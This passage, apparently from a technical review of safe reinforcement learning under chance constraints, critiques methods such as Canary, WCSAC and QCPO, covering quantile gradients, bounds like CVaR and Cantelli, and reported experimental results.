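SPG-Actor-Critic was the only method to reach the target on Lunar Lander, and its return was close to that of the unconstrained agent. The comparison with the cumulative-cost baseline is harder to interpret. A policy that satisfied the strict expected-cost limit from the paper's theory would have landed safely at least 95% of the time. The baseline did so 89.0% of the time, so it either missed that limit or had a looser one. On Safety Gym, the mean safety of 79.9% has a standard deviation of 39.9 points, as it would if four-fifths of the values were near 100% and the rest near zero. The CarGoal1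 comparison may therefore depend on a few complete failures.

Their convergence theorems assume that training almost maximises the Lagrangian before each change in λ, but the experiments take only a single gradient step. The guarantees also apply to averages over the policies visited during training, so they don't show that the last policy is safe.

### The gradient of a quantile

Li and colleagues work with the quantile form of the constraint. Let F(x; θ) be the probability that C is at most x. The quantile q = q₁₋ε(θ) satisfies

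F(q; θ) = 1 − ε.

When θ changes, F changes both because q moves and because the whole distribution shifts. The right-hand side is constant, so these two effects must cancel:

f(q) ∇q + ∇F(q) = 0, and therefore ∇q = −∇F(q)/f(q).

Here f(q) is the probability density of C at q, and ∇F(q) is the gradient with q held fixed. If the density is 0.01 per unit of cost, raising F at q by one percentage point lowers the quantile by about one unit. When fewer episodes have costs near q, the same change in probability moves the quantile further.

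The derivation needs a smooth cost distribution. Safety Gym costs count whole time steps, so a quantile of the undiscounted cost jumps from one whole number to the next and has no useful gradient. The numerator, −∇F(q), is still meaningful because it is the gradient of P(C > q).

Li and colleagues keep the numerator and drop the density f, which is hard to estimate without prior knowledge of the environment. Since f is positive, dividing by it rescales the gradient without changing its direction. Dropping f does change the meaning of λ, from a penalty per unit of cost to a penalty per unit of violation probability, as in the driving example. Training adjusts λ anyway, so the same policies can balance return against safety, though the path to them may differ.

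The convergence proof doesn't cover this shortcut, because the proof uses the true gradient of the Lagrangian in place of the implemented policy update. Its optimality step also assumes that the Lagrangian is strictly concave in the policy parameters, which generally isn't true when the policy is a neural network.

The preprint also has a sign error. Since F(q) = E[I(C ≤ q)], the score-function formula gives

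∇F(q) = E[ I(C ≤ q) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ],

but equation 8 puts a minus sign in front. The error carries over into the policy update in equation 11 and the version for PPO in equation 16, both of which subtract λ from episodes *within* the quantile. With R for the episode's return, the update should follow

E[ (R − λ I(C > q)) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ].

Replacing −λ I(C > q) with +λ I(C ≤ q) gives the same result, because the two differ by a constant and the scores average to zero. In the driving example, with q as the limit, the correct penalty term is −0.05λ, but the printed one is +0.05λ, which makes fast driving more likely. A later line adds the gradient of a loss instead of subtracting it, but this second error would also reverse the reward, so it doesn't correct the penalty.

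The error is probably only in the text, because the trained policies came within two percentage points of the required safety on all three tasks. A reversed penalty would have pushed them towards more violations as λ rose. But anyone who implements the algorithm from the printed equations would get the reversed penalty.

The corrected formulas may still have a different problem, because they use the cost from the current state onwards, not the cost of the whole episode. If a robot has 14 collisions before some state and 3 after it, the episode exceeds a limit of 15, but the cost from that state onwards is only 3. The policy can't make up for the omission, because it doesn't receive the cost accumulated so far as an input either.

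### Twenty violations in a thousand episodes

All of these estimators have to learn from events that a good policy makes rare. In N independent episodes, the observed fraction of violations has a standard error, relative to p, of

√((1 − p)/(pN)).

At p = 0.02, 1,000 episodes contain about 20 violations, and the relative standard error is about 22%. At p = 0.002, they contain about two, and the error rises to 71%. About one in seven such batches contains no violations, so its estimate of ∇p is exactly zero. Reducing the error to 22% again takes about 10,000 episodes, or ten million steps if each episode lasts 1,000.

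The gradient estimate is usually noisier than the estimate of p, because each violation adds the scores of many irrelevant actions. In the driving example, 4% of fast trips exceed the limit, so p is 0.02 at x = 0.5. With one decision per trip, 1,000 trips give a gradient with a relative error of about 22%. If the car instead makes 100 such choices per trip using the same parameter, and only one of them affects the violation, the other 99 scores average to zero but still add noise. The relative error rises to about 224%, and the estimate from a single batch would often have the wrong sign. Without a critic or another way to filter out this noise, the engineer would need a hundred times as many trips to get back to 22%.

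The quantile form provides data more steadily. If ε = 0.05, about 50 of every 1,000 episodes lie above the estimated quantile, whatever the value of p, so even a policy that hardly ever exceeds d still yields information about its highest-cost episodes. The quantile is an estimate, though, and Li and colleagues smooth it by moving it only part of the way towards each new batch's value.

### A model-free method with a guarantee

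Lu and Yi's 2026 paper includes a policy gradient algorithm that needs no model of the environment and comes with a bound on the number of samples. It works with p̃, the probability of failing the rounded test, and minimises

−(1 − γ)J + (β/2)(p̃ + 2ρ − ε + z)², with z ≥ 0.

The constant β sets the penalty's strength, and ρ is a safety margin. The variable z absorbs any unused risk, so with the best z, the penalty applies only when p̃ is above ε − 2ρ.

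Each gradient estimate uses three independent sets of trajectories:

1. To estimate the gradient of the return, the agent stops each run at a random step, with later steps less likely in line with the discount factor. The method multiplies the reward at that step by the sum of the scores so far.
2. To estimate the gradient of p̃, the agent tracks its budget for a fixed number of steps. The method adds up the scores of the runs that fail the rounded test.
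3. To estimate p̃ itself, the method counts failures in a further set of runs.

The gradient of the penalty multiplies p̃'s distance above the threshold by ∇p̃. These two factors have to be estimated from independent sets of runs, because using the same runs for both would correlate their errors and bias the product.

To reduce noise, the algorithm occasionally estimates the gradient from a large batch. In between, it uses small batches to estimate how much the gradient has changed since the last update. It does this by evaluating the gradient on the same runs under the new and old parameters, reweighting the runs for the change in their probability, and taking the difference. When the policy has changed only a little, most of the noise cancels in the subtraction.

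The convergence guarantee concerns the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a constrained optimum satisfies under standard regularity assumptions. The KKT residual measures how far the algorithm is from meeting these conditions, and it has three parts: the remaining slope of the Lagrangian, the amount by which the violation probability exceeds its tightened limit, and any positive Lagrange multiplier on a constraint that isn't tight. Lu and Yi show that bringing the expected residual below r takes a number of environment steps that grows roughly as r⁻³, so halving r takes about eight times as many steps. The result doesn't establish how close the policy is to the best one overall. It applies to a policy drawn at random from those visited in training, and that policy must then pass a separate safety test.

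The theorem also needs a strong assumption. Training with a fixed β normally settles a little above the threshold, where β times the excess equals the multiplier λ*. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the excess is at most a constant times the remaining distance from a stationary point of the penalised problem. At an exact stationary point, the excess and the gradient of the penalty would then be zero, so the gradient of the return would have to be zero too. For arbitrarily small r, the assumption can therefore hold only where the constraint does not reduce the return, which is the least interesting case.

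Their experiment used a problem with eight decision states in a row, each with a safe and a risky action, and allowed a violation probability of 0.13. The margin lowered the training threshold to 0.123. After 250,000 updates and 168 million trajectories, the last policy had a violation probability of 0.1277, which was above the training threshold, as expected, but within the original limit. Its return was 4.362. The policy drawn at random for the guarantee, from update 59,611, had a return of 4.295 and a violation probability of 0.126.

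A numerical search by Lu and Yi found a stochastic policy that earned 4.510 at a violation probability of exactly 0.13, which is 0.147 more than the last policy earned. Very little of this gap comes from unused risk. Under the paper's transition probabilities, always choosing the safe action earns about 3.16 and leads to a violation in about 1.7% of episodes. Using that policy in 2% of episodes and the policy from the search in the rest would earn about 4.48 at the last policy's violation probability. If such mixtures are allowed, at least 0.12 of the 0.147 gap comes from imperfect optimisation, even though the problem has only eight decisions and training used 168 million trajectories.

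## What is lost when the probability is replaced by a safer bound?

Good policies rarely violate the limit, so an algorithm has few violations to learn from. Many methods therefore constrain another quantity that is easier to estimate and never smaller than the violation probability p. Requiring that quantity to be at most ε guarantees that p is too, and this stricter constraint is called a *safe approximation* of the original. A policy that only just meets it usually still has p below ε, and that gap is the part of the overshoot called *inequality slack*.

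### Counting unsafe steps

The usual safe approximation of the safe-set requirement is the limit on unsafe steps from the first section, E[U] ≤ ε, where U is the number of unsafe steps in an episode of T+1 steps. This limit guarantees p ≤ ε by the union bound, because the probability that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of each step's probability of being unsafe, which equals E[U]. Chen and colleagues, who credit this guarantee to earlier work, write the limit as a requirement that the average share of safe steps be at least 1 − ε/(T+1).

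E[U] is the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. If a fraction p of episodes become unsafe, and those episodes have m unsafe steps on average, then E[U] = mp, so the per-step limit allows a violation probability of only ε/m. For example, with 100 steps and ε = 10%, 99.9% of all steps must be safe. A policy whose unsafe episodes stay unsafe for 10 steps may then fail in only 1% of episodes, whereas one whose failures last a single step may fail in the full 10%. The approximation is therefore worst for robots that get stuck in an unsafe state.

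To bound the lost return, Chen and colleagues add a third, looser constraint. If p ≤ ε, then on average at most a fraction ε of steps can be unsafe, because even an episode that is unsafe throughout contributes only its own steps. Let K(u) be the highest return when the average fraction of unsafe steps is at most u. Then

K(ε/(T+1)) ≤ J*(ε) ≤ K(ε).

K limits an expected cost, so it is concave if the agent may use any stochastic policy, and it never rises above its tangent. The slope of the tangent at the strict limit is the multiplier λ̂* of the strict problem. Loosening the limit from ε/(T+1) to ε therefore raises the best return by at most

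λ̂* (ε − ε/(T+1)) = λ̂* εT/(T+1),

and the per-step constraint can't cost more than that.

The true loss may be much smaller than the bound, because the bound extends the slope at the strict limit all the way to the loose limit, which is T+1 times as large. For example, with 100 steps, ε = 10% and K(u) = 10 + 40√u, the slope at the strict limit of 0.1% is about 632, so the bound allows a loss of 62.6. But even moving to the loose limit of 10% would raise K by only 11.4.

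Chen and colleagues checked the bound on two navigation tasks. They trained policies with a range of fixed weights on safety, applied either to single steps or to whole episodes, and measured each policy's return and safety over 500 episodes. At the same level of safety, the policies trained with whole-episode weights generally had higher returns, which stayed below the theoretical upper bound. The gap allowed by the bound narrowed as safety rose in the first task, which had five obstacles and a flexible policy, but not noticeably in the second, which had one obstacle, longer episodes and a much simpler policy.

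Comparing policies at equal measured safety excludes the inequality slack, because the comparison ignores the limit each policy was supposed to meet. The remaining difference comes from penalising unsafe steps, which ranks policies differently than the probability of failure does. Suppose one route leads to ten unsafe steps in 1% of episodes and another leads to one unsafe step in 5% of episodes. The first averages 0.10 unsafe steps per episode and the second 0.05, so the per-step penalty favours the second route, although it fails five times as often. An engineer who measures the failure probability p can loosen the limit to use up the slack, but that doesn't correct the ranking.

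### Counting unsafe windows

Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a compromise between the per-step constraint and the original one, whose gradient is noisy. They consider every window of w consecutive steps and count a window as safe only if all its steps are safe. An episode is safe exactly when all its windows are, so, by the union bound again, p ≤ ε whenever the expected number of unsafe windows is at most ε. Setting w = 1 gives the per-step constraint, and setting w to the episode length gives the original one.

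Chen and Paternain argue that longer windows reduce the bias, because the constraint approaches the original one. They prove that the expected number of safe windows never increases as the window length w grows. But the total number of windows also falls, which lowers the number that must be safe, so the proof doesn't show that the constraint becomes less strict.

As the window length w grows, the bound can become stricter before it loosens. Suppose steps 46 to 55 of a 100-step episode are unsafe. The episode then has 10 unsafe windows if w = 1, 20 if w = 11, and one if w = 100. With ε = 10%, the bound allows such failures in at most 1%, 0.5% and 10% of episodes respectively.

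Their training algorithm avoids the problem because it doesn't enforce the window limit. It gives the agent a bonus of λ for each safe window, but adjusts λ according to whether whole episodes are safe often enough. In principle, this removes the inequality slack for any w, and the choice of window affects only the ranking of policies and the noise in the gradient. Chen and Paternain tested the algorithm on six tasks with a simulated ball or car and report a better trade-off between return and safety than with either extreme.

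### Averaging the worst episodes

When the constraint limits total cost to d, a common safe approximation is to require CVaR ≤ d, where CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes. This guarantees that the probability p of exceeding d is at most ε, because if more than a fraction ε of episodes exceeded d, all of the worst fraction ε would exceed it, and so would their average.

Training methods usually compute CVaR from a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

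CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(0, C − η)]/ε }.

The best η is the quantile q₁₋ε. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst episodes exceed the quantile.

The formula also shows where the slack comes from. For any η below d, the ratio max(0, C − η)/(d − η) is at least 1 whenever C exceeds d, and it is never negative. Its expected value is therefore at least p. Requiring this expected value to be at most ε gives

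η + E[max(0, C − η)]/ε ≤ d,

and CVaR uses the η that makes this easiest to satisfy. But an episode with a cost between η and d adds to the expected value even though it complies, and an episode far above d may count many times over.

Suppose 99% of episodes have a cost of 5 and the other 1% have a cost of 600, with a cost limit d = 15 and an allowed violation probability ε = 2%. The policy satisfies the probabilistic constraint, since it exceeds the limit in only 1% of episodes. But CVaR, the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes, is 302.5, because half of those episodes have a cost of 600 and half have a cost of 5. That is about twenty times the limit, so a CVaR constraint rejects the policy. A designer who cares only about how often violations occur loses return without gaining any safety they need.

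### Using only the mean and variance

Cantelli's inequality bounds the tail with two numbers, the mean cost μ and its standard deviation σ. Suppose μ is below d, and let k = d − μ. For any u ≥ 0, the squared ratio ((C − μ + u)/(k + u))² is at least 1 whenever C ≥ d. Its expected value is therefore at least p:

p ≤ (σ² + u²)/(k + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/k, which gives

p ≤ σ²/(σ² + k²).

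Setting this bound to at most ε and rearranging gives the Cantelli constraint:

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)², with μ ≤ d.

The condition on the mean is necessary because squaring d − μ removes its sign. If the limit is 15 and a policy's cost is 20 in every episode, the variance is zero and the policy would pass the first test, although every episode violates the limit.

For ε = 2%, the mean must lie at least √49 = 7 standard deviations below the limit, whatever the shape of the distribution. The exact constraint and CVaR require a gap that depends on the shape. For three common distributions, the smallest permitted gaps, in standard deviations, and the resulting violation probabilities are:

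| Distribution of cost | Exact constraint | CVaR | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.66; p = 2% | 1.70; p = 1% | 7.0; p = 0 |
| Normal | 2.05; p = 2% | 2.42; p = 0.8% | 7.0; p ≈ 10⁻¹² |
| Exponential | 2.91; p = 2% | 3.91; p = 0.7% | 7.0; p = 0.03% |

A robot with an energy limit of 150 units, whose energy use is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, may use about 129 units on average under the exact constraint, 126 under CVaR and only 80 under Cantelli. Making its energy use more predictable helps most under Cantelli, where reducing the standard deviation by one unit raises the allowed average by seven.

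No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter than Cantelli's. If d is k standard deviations above the mean μ, a policy's cost could be d with probability 1/(1 + k²) and μ − σ/k otherwise. This distribution has the required mean and variance, and for any k below 7 its probability of reaching d is more than 2%. Tangri and Calliess point out that the Cantelli constraint is equivalent to limiting the highest CVaR among all distributions with the same mean and variance. Every policy that meets the Cantelli constraint therefore also meets the CVaR constraint.

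### How Canary enforces the constraint

Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, trains a policy under the Cantelli constraint. To use a policy gradient, it needs to attribute the variance of the total cost to individual steps. The variance is E[C²] − μ², and the squared cost is a sum over steps:

C² = Σₜ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ).

Here cₜ is the cost at step t and yₜ is the cost accumulated before it. With discounting, the terms also include powers of γ. If each collision has a cost of 1, the first adds 1 to C² and the fifteenth adds 1 + 2 × 14 = 29. Canary therefore includes the accumulated cost in the state. The other part of the variance, μ², isn't the expected value of any sum over steps, so Canary estimates the change in μ and squares the result.

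The updates extend Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. Data from the current policy can predict the return and cost of a new policy only if the two are similar. CPO therefore searches a *trust region*, a set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current ones by at most a set average amount. Canary makes the same kind of prediction for B = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (d − μ)², which must be at most zero, and then chooses one of three updates:

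1. If the trust region contains policies predicted to meet both the Cantelli constraint and the mean limit, Canary moves to the one with the highest predicted return.
2. If only the mean limit is within reach, Canary ignores return and lowers B as far as it can while keeping the predicted mean cost within d.
3. If even the mean limit is out of reach, Canary ignores return and lowers the mean cost.

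The mean limit comes first because the Cantelli constraint is meaningless without it. Canary approximates the return and both constraints with linear functions, solves the resulting problem exactly, and shortens the step if the new policy fails a check against the original conditions.

Tangri and Calliess prove a limit on how far B can rise above zero after an update of the first kind. The limit is proportional to 1/(1 − γ_c)², where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. Their experiments use γ_c = 1, which makes the limit infinite, so it guarantees nothing about the policies they trained. The limit also leaves out errors in the estimated costs. The evidence for Canary's safety therefore comes from the experiments.

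### What the caution cost

Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with four other methods on three simulated tasks, using 30 random seeds and ε = 0.02. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot earns reward for running forwards and incurs a cost for the energy it uses, with a cost limit of 150. In PointGoal, a robot moves towards a goal among hazards, with a cost limit of 100. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid where each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost, with a cost limit of 5.5.

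PPO ignored the constraint. CPO used the indicator cost, so it constrained the violation probability directly. The other two methods constrained CVaR. CPPO adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, and CVaR-CPO combines CPO's updates with a critic that predicts the whole distribution of future cost. Each entry below gives the violation probability, the share of runs that complied and the return. The violation probability and return are averages over the second half of training, and a run complied if its own average violation probability was at most 0.02.

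| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.694; 0%; 1,321 | 0.512; 0%; 69.0 | 0.308; 0%; 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.030; 0%; 203 | 0.060; 0%; 12.1 | 0.041; 7%; 0.96 |
| CPPO | 0.048; 3%; 48 | 0.045; 47%; 7.3 | 0.354; 0%; 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 0.038; 0%; 123 | 0.015; 87%; 6.4 | 0.020; 53%; 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.002; 100%; 81 | 0.011; 87%; 4.0 | 0.016; 87%; 0.67 |

On EcoAnt, Canary stayed within the risk limit in every run but used only a tenth of the allowed risk. CPO achieved two and a half times the return, but it broke the limit in every run, so the 122-unit difference in return isn't due to Canary's caution alone.

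Mixing the two policies gives a better estimate of the lost return. Aеmixture that used a policy with CPO's average results in 64% of episodes, and one with Canary's in the rest, would violate the limit in 2% of episodes and earn about 159. If the designer allows such mixtures, Canary's return was at least 78 below the best compliant return, a loss of about half. If each policy has to comply on its own, the table isn't enough to estimate Canary's loss, since no other method complied in more than one run.

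The EcoAnt results also show that a safe approximation ensures the original constraint is met only if the trained policy satisfies the approximation. Although CVaR is the stricter constraint, both CVaR methods violated the limit more often than CPO and achieved lower returns.

On PointGoal, Canary and CVaR-CPO each failed to comply in four of 30 runs. Canary's average violation probability was lower, but these results are no evidence that its extra caution made it more reliable on this task. CVaR-CPO had a higher return, 6.4 against 4.0, but the standard errors are 2.0 and 0.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

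Canary's average violation probability of 0.016 on IcyLake is close to the target but combines very different runs. The standard error of 0.007 implies a standard deviation of about 0.04 across the 30 runs. Since 26 runs stayed within 0.02, at least one of the other four must have had a violation probability of about 10% or more. Canary also had the lowest return of the five methods, at 0.67. CVaR-CPO had a return of 0.93 and an average violation probability right at the limit, but it complied in only about half its runs.

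### Inequality slack and optimiser slack

A policy can end up too cautious because training stops inside the region that the Cantelli constraint allows, although a policy closer to the edge might earn more. Tangri and Calliess call this *optimiser slack*. To separate it from inequality slack, they checked whether the average of B over the second half of each run was positive or negative.

On EcoAnt and PointGoal, B was positive in every run. The policies had not met the Cantelli constraint at all, so none of their overshoot was optimiser slack. Typical gaps between the mean and the limit were 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, short of the required 7.0. With these gaps, Cantelli's inequality guarantees violation probabilities of at most 2.6% and 3.8%, both above the limit of 2%. The actual values were 0.2% and 1.1%, because the costs had much lighter tails than the worst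 case. (The tails were still far heavier than a normal distribution would predict.)

Tangri and Calliess see an advantage in a loose bound because a policy that misses the Cantelli constraint through estimation error may still meet the original one. But the margin depends on the task, and on PointGoal it was too small for four of the runs to meet the original constraint. Because training did not fully satisfy the Cantelli constraint, the measured overshoot probably understates how cautious that constraint would make the policies.

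In 22 of the 30 IcyLake runs, by contrast, B was negative, so the policy stopped inside the permitted region and had both kinds of slack. In a separate test on the same task, with a cost limit of 15 and 500 seeds, Tangri and Calliess varied ε, and violation probabilities settled between a quarter and half of ε.

This method classifies the unused risk but doesn't measure the return lost to each kind of slack. A run with positive B may also have spent many updates in recovery, where Canary doesn't optimise return. If so, some of the low return on EcoAnt and PointGoal may come from policies that earn less than they could at the risk they take, and neither kind of slack includes that loss.

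### The case for a loose but stable bound

Tangri and Calliess's main reply to the charge of excessive caution is that the Cantelli constraint is easier to estimate when ε is small. They compare methods by relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For a batch of N episodes, it scales as follows, both for the value of the constraint and for its gradient:

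| Constraint | Episodes that contribute | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Those with C > d, a fraction p | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | Those above the quantile, a fraction ε | 1/(εN) |
| Cantelli | Those with any cost, a fraction f | 1/(fN) |

In a batch of 1,000 episodes with p = 0.002 and ε = 0.02, about two episodes contribute to the indicator estimate and 20 to the CVaR estimate. If every episode has some cost, as with energy use, all 1,000 contribute to the Cantelli estimate. A smaller ε reduces the first two numbers but not the third.

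The difference matters more when batches are small. Each update on EcoAnt used 20 parallel simulations. If each simulation supplied one complete episode and p were 2%, about two-thirds of the batches would contain no violation, and the worst 2% of a batch would be less than one episode. Tangri and Calliess also measured the relative variances on IcyLake over 30 seeds. They grew as ε shrank for the indicator and CVaR but stayed flat for Cantelli, as the theory predicts, even though the methods used critics and the theory does not.

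The theory assumes that costs are non-negative, that the limit and the quantile are positive, and that the probability of a cost exactly equal to the quantile is zero. It also assumes that costs are *dense*, meaning that f is greater than ε. If only 1% of episodes have any cost and ε is 2%, Cantelli loses its advantage over CVaR. Finally, the theory assumes that the distance between each constraint's value and zero stays in proportion to the part estimated from samples. Without this condition, CVaR can do better than the table suggests. When costs are bounded and the policy keeps a fixed distance from the limit, the relative variance of CVaR's value falls as ε shrinks, although the relative variance of its gradient still grows.

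Another assumption is that contributions don't vary too much among the episodes that contribute. Their average squared contribution, divided by the square of their average contribution, must stay below a constant that doesn't depend on p, ε or f. The assumption fails when rare disasters dominate the variance. In the earlier example, where 99% of episodes have a cost of 5 and 1% have a cost of 600, every episode contributes to E[C²], but the disasters account for more than 99% of it. The relative variance of an estimate of E[C²] is therefore about 98/N, almost the same as the 99/N for the indicator.

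The most demanding assumption is that the two parts of the Cantelli gradient do not nearly cancel:

∇B = (1/ε − 1)∇E[C²] + 2(d − μ/ε)∇μ.

Suppose d is 150, μ is 80, ε is 0.02, and a change in the policy raises the cost of every episode by the same small amount. Per unit of added cost, the first part is 7,840 and the second is −7,700, which leaves a signal of 140. With ε = 0.002, the parts are 79,840 and −79,700, and the signal is still 140. The parts are about ten times larger, and the noise in their estimates can grow with them. The assumption is more plausible for policy changes that also affect the variance of the cost, because the part of the signal that comes from the variance grows as ε shrinks. The gradient that Canary uses needs one further condition, because the algorithm has to estimate μ from the same batch.

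The training results only partly fit the theory. Canary's violation probability varied least during the second half of training on all three tasks, which Tangri and Calliess attribute partly to its stable estimates. But a probability near zero has less room to vary. On EcoAnt, Canary's standard deviation was 0.0014, about 70% of its violation probability, while CPO's was 0.0042, or 14% of its violation probability. Canary's fluctuations may therefore be smaller largely because it keeps the violation probability so low.

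The Cantelli constraint also becomes much stricter as ε falls. The required gap between the mean cost and the limit grows roughly as 1/√ε, reaching 9.9 standard deviations at ε = 1% and 31.6 at 0.1%. For a normally distributed cost, the exact constraint requires 2.3 and 3.1, and CVaR requires 2.7 and 3.4. With non-negative costs and a limit of 150, no policy with a standard deviation above 4.7 can satisfy the Cantelli constraint at ε = 0.1%, even if its cost never exceeds the limit.

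## What happens when the tail of the cost is estimated wrongly?

The Cantelli constraint is strict because it allows for every cost distribution with the same mean and variance. Other methods instead train a *distributional critic*, which predicts the whole distribution of future cost rather than just its average, and compute a quantile or CVaR from the predicted tail. If that tail is too long, the policy stays further from the limit than it needs to and may lose return. If it is too short, the policy breaks the limit while the critic predicts that it complies.

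### Gaussian tails

Yang, Simão and two co-authors published an early method of this kind, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), in 2021. For each state and action, its critic learns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the remaining cost and treats that cost as normally distributed. CVaR then has a simple formula:

CVaR = μ + kσ, with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(1−ε))/ε.

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The factor k is 1.75 for ε = 10% and 2.42 for ε = 2%.

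*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), a forerunner of WCSAC, used a Gaussian for convenience, because the method needed a CVaR for every data point at every update and the Gaussian formula takes little compute. The paper acknowledges that a Gaussian has a light tail but argues that this matters little in its driving tasks, because the fixed penalty for a collision puts an upper bound on losses. That bound doesn't help with a probabilistic constraint, which limits how often violations occur, whatever their size.

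Suppose the critic knows μ and σ exactly, and training brings the Gaussian CVaR exactly to the limit. The true violation probability still depends on the real shape of the cost:

| ε | Gap between mean and limit | Uniform cost | Normal cost | Exponential cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75σ | 0 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 2.06σ | 0 | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 2.42σ | 0 | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 3.37σ | 0 | 0.04% | 1.3% |

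If the cost is uniform, the policy never violates the limit and leaves its whole risk allowance unused. If the cost is exponential, the extra strictness of CVaR makes up for assuming the wrong distribution shape when the allowed violation rate is 10% or 5%, but not when it is 2%. At an allowed rate of 0.1%, the policy violates the limit thirteen times as often as allowed.

Tangri and Calliess checked the Gaussian assumption against the policies that Canary had trained. The typical gap was 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, for which a Gaussian tail predicts violation probabilities of around 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The actual probabilities were about two million times higher on EcoAnt and thirty thousand times higher on PointGoal. An engineer who used a Gaussian to certify the EcoAnt policy would expect one violation in a billion episodes, when the actual rate is one in 500.

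For a policy trained under a Gaussian constraint, however, the estimated violation probability could not be wrong by a factor of a million. At ε = 2%, WCSAC keeps the mean cost 2.42 standard deviations below the limit, and Cantelli's inequality then caps the violation probability at 14.6%, about seven times ε. The ratios are so large for Canary's policies because their costs are far enough from the limit that a Gaussian gives almost no probability of exceeding it. Tangri and Calliess didn't train WCSAC itself, since it learns from stored data, unlike their other methods.

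WCSAC has another problem, which a more accurate estimate of the tail would not solve. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, point out that it constrains the average of many CVaRs, not the CVaR of the total cost. Suppose half of all episodes take place in an easy room and always cost 5, and the other half in a hard room and always cost 21. The CVaRs for the two rooms are then 5 and 21, and their average of 13 satisfies a limit of 15, even though half the episodes exceed that limit.

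Experiments with WCSAC have given conflicting results. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports significant violations on two tasks, including one with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) re-implemented WCSAC with ε = 0.1 and found that the measured CVaR stayed within the limit in every run on two of its four tasks, including HalfCheetah. But that test used only three runs per task and a fixed penalty weight of 5. A large enough fixed penalty can keep a policy safe even if the critic is wrong.

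In WCSAC, the critic also affects the penalty, because the Lagrange multiplier λ responds to the critic's estimate of risk. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, λ stays low and the agent keeps violating the limit. The paper makes this criticism of a later version of WCSAC, which learns quantiles instead of a Gaussian, so a more flexible distribution doesn't remove the problem.

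### How QCPO learns the tail

Jung and colleagues designed QCPO to constrain the quantile q₁₋ε directly and to learn how fast the tail falls off. Their first difficulty was that a quantile isn't a sum over steps. The expected cost from a state is the expected cost of the next step plus the expected cost from the state after it. Quantiles don't add up in this way, but they do so approximately if each possible step has a weight w:

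q(s) ≈ E[ w (c + γ q(s′)) ].

The weight is proportional to the probability density of the total cost at the quantile q(s), given the next state s′. The weights average 1 and are larger for steps that often lead to costs near that quantile.

QCPO turns these weights into an added cost:

c̃ = (w − 1)(c + γ q(s′)).

The quantile at the start of the episode is then approximately the expected discounted sum of c + c̃, which an ordinary policy gradient can handle. The added cost c̃ is positive for actions that tend to lead to the quantile and negative for actions that rarely do.

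For example, suppose ε = 0.1 and γ = 1, and a robot chooses with equal probability between an open hall, where its cost is uniform between 0 and 5, and a crowded aisle, where it is uniform between 0 and 20. The true 90% quantile is 16, because one in five aisle trips costs more than that and no hall trip does. The hall gets a weight of 0 and the aisle a weight of 2. These weights give added costs of −4.5 for the hall and 18 for the aisle, which correctly steer the robot towards the hall.

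The weighted formula gives a quantile of 18, which is 2 too high, because the aisle's own 90% quantile is 18. If the limit were 17, the formula would classify a compliant policy as violating the constraint. Jung and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the cumulative distribution has a nearly constant slope around the quantile. Their bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so single-step errors may accumulate to a hundred times their size when γ = 0.99.

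The derivation relies on two more simplifications. It holds the added cost fixed at its value under the previous policy, which is reasonable while PPO keeps the new policy close to the old one. It also assumes that an action fully determines the next state, but in two of the three test tasks the next goal appears at a random place.

The weights require the density near the quantile, where episodes are scarce, so QCPO fits a curve to the tail. A neural network predicts the cost at a fixed set of quantile levels. Two more networks choose α and β so that a Weibull tail,

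P(C > x) = exp(−(x/β)^α),

matches the highest of these quantiles. The form comes from large-deviation theory, which studies how quickly the probability of an unusual average shrinks as the number of terms n grows. The probability that the average exceeds x falls roughly as exp(−n I(x)), where I is the *rate function*. Nobody can work out I for a realistic agent, so Jung and colleagues approximate it by a power of x and learn the power from data.

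A Gaussian fixes α, the power of the cost x in the rate function, at 2. If 10% of episodes cost more than 10 and 1% cost more than 20, the Weibull fit gives α = 1 and predicts that 0.1% cost more than 30. With α = 2 and the same 10% point, the costs exceeded by 1% and 0.1% of episodes would be only 14 and 17. The Weibull fit still extrapolates beyond the highest fitted quantile, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the rate function is a power of x.

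In 2022, Jung and colleagues tested QCPO and WCSAC at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, on the same three Safety Gym tasks as their expected-cost version of PPO. QCPO kept the violation probability close to the requested level on all three. WCSAC stayed at or below the requested level on the easiest task but missed it on the other two. On the easiest task, where both methods complied, QCPO had the higher return at each ε. (In the later comparison with TQPO, it ended slightly too safe and earned far less than its rival.)

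Jung and colleagues attribute WCSAC's violations to its Gaussian tail. This is plausible, because a policy that actually met the stricter CVaR constraint would also have met the probabilistic one. But WCSAC and QCPO also differ in their constraints and in how they train the policy, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the tail's shape. Running QCPO with a Gaussian tail would have been a more direct test.

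### Critics that learn from their own predictions

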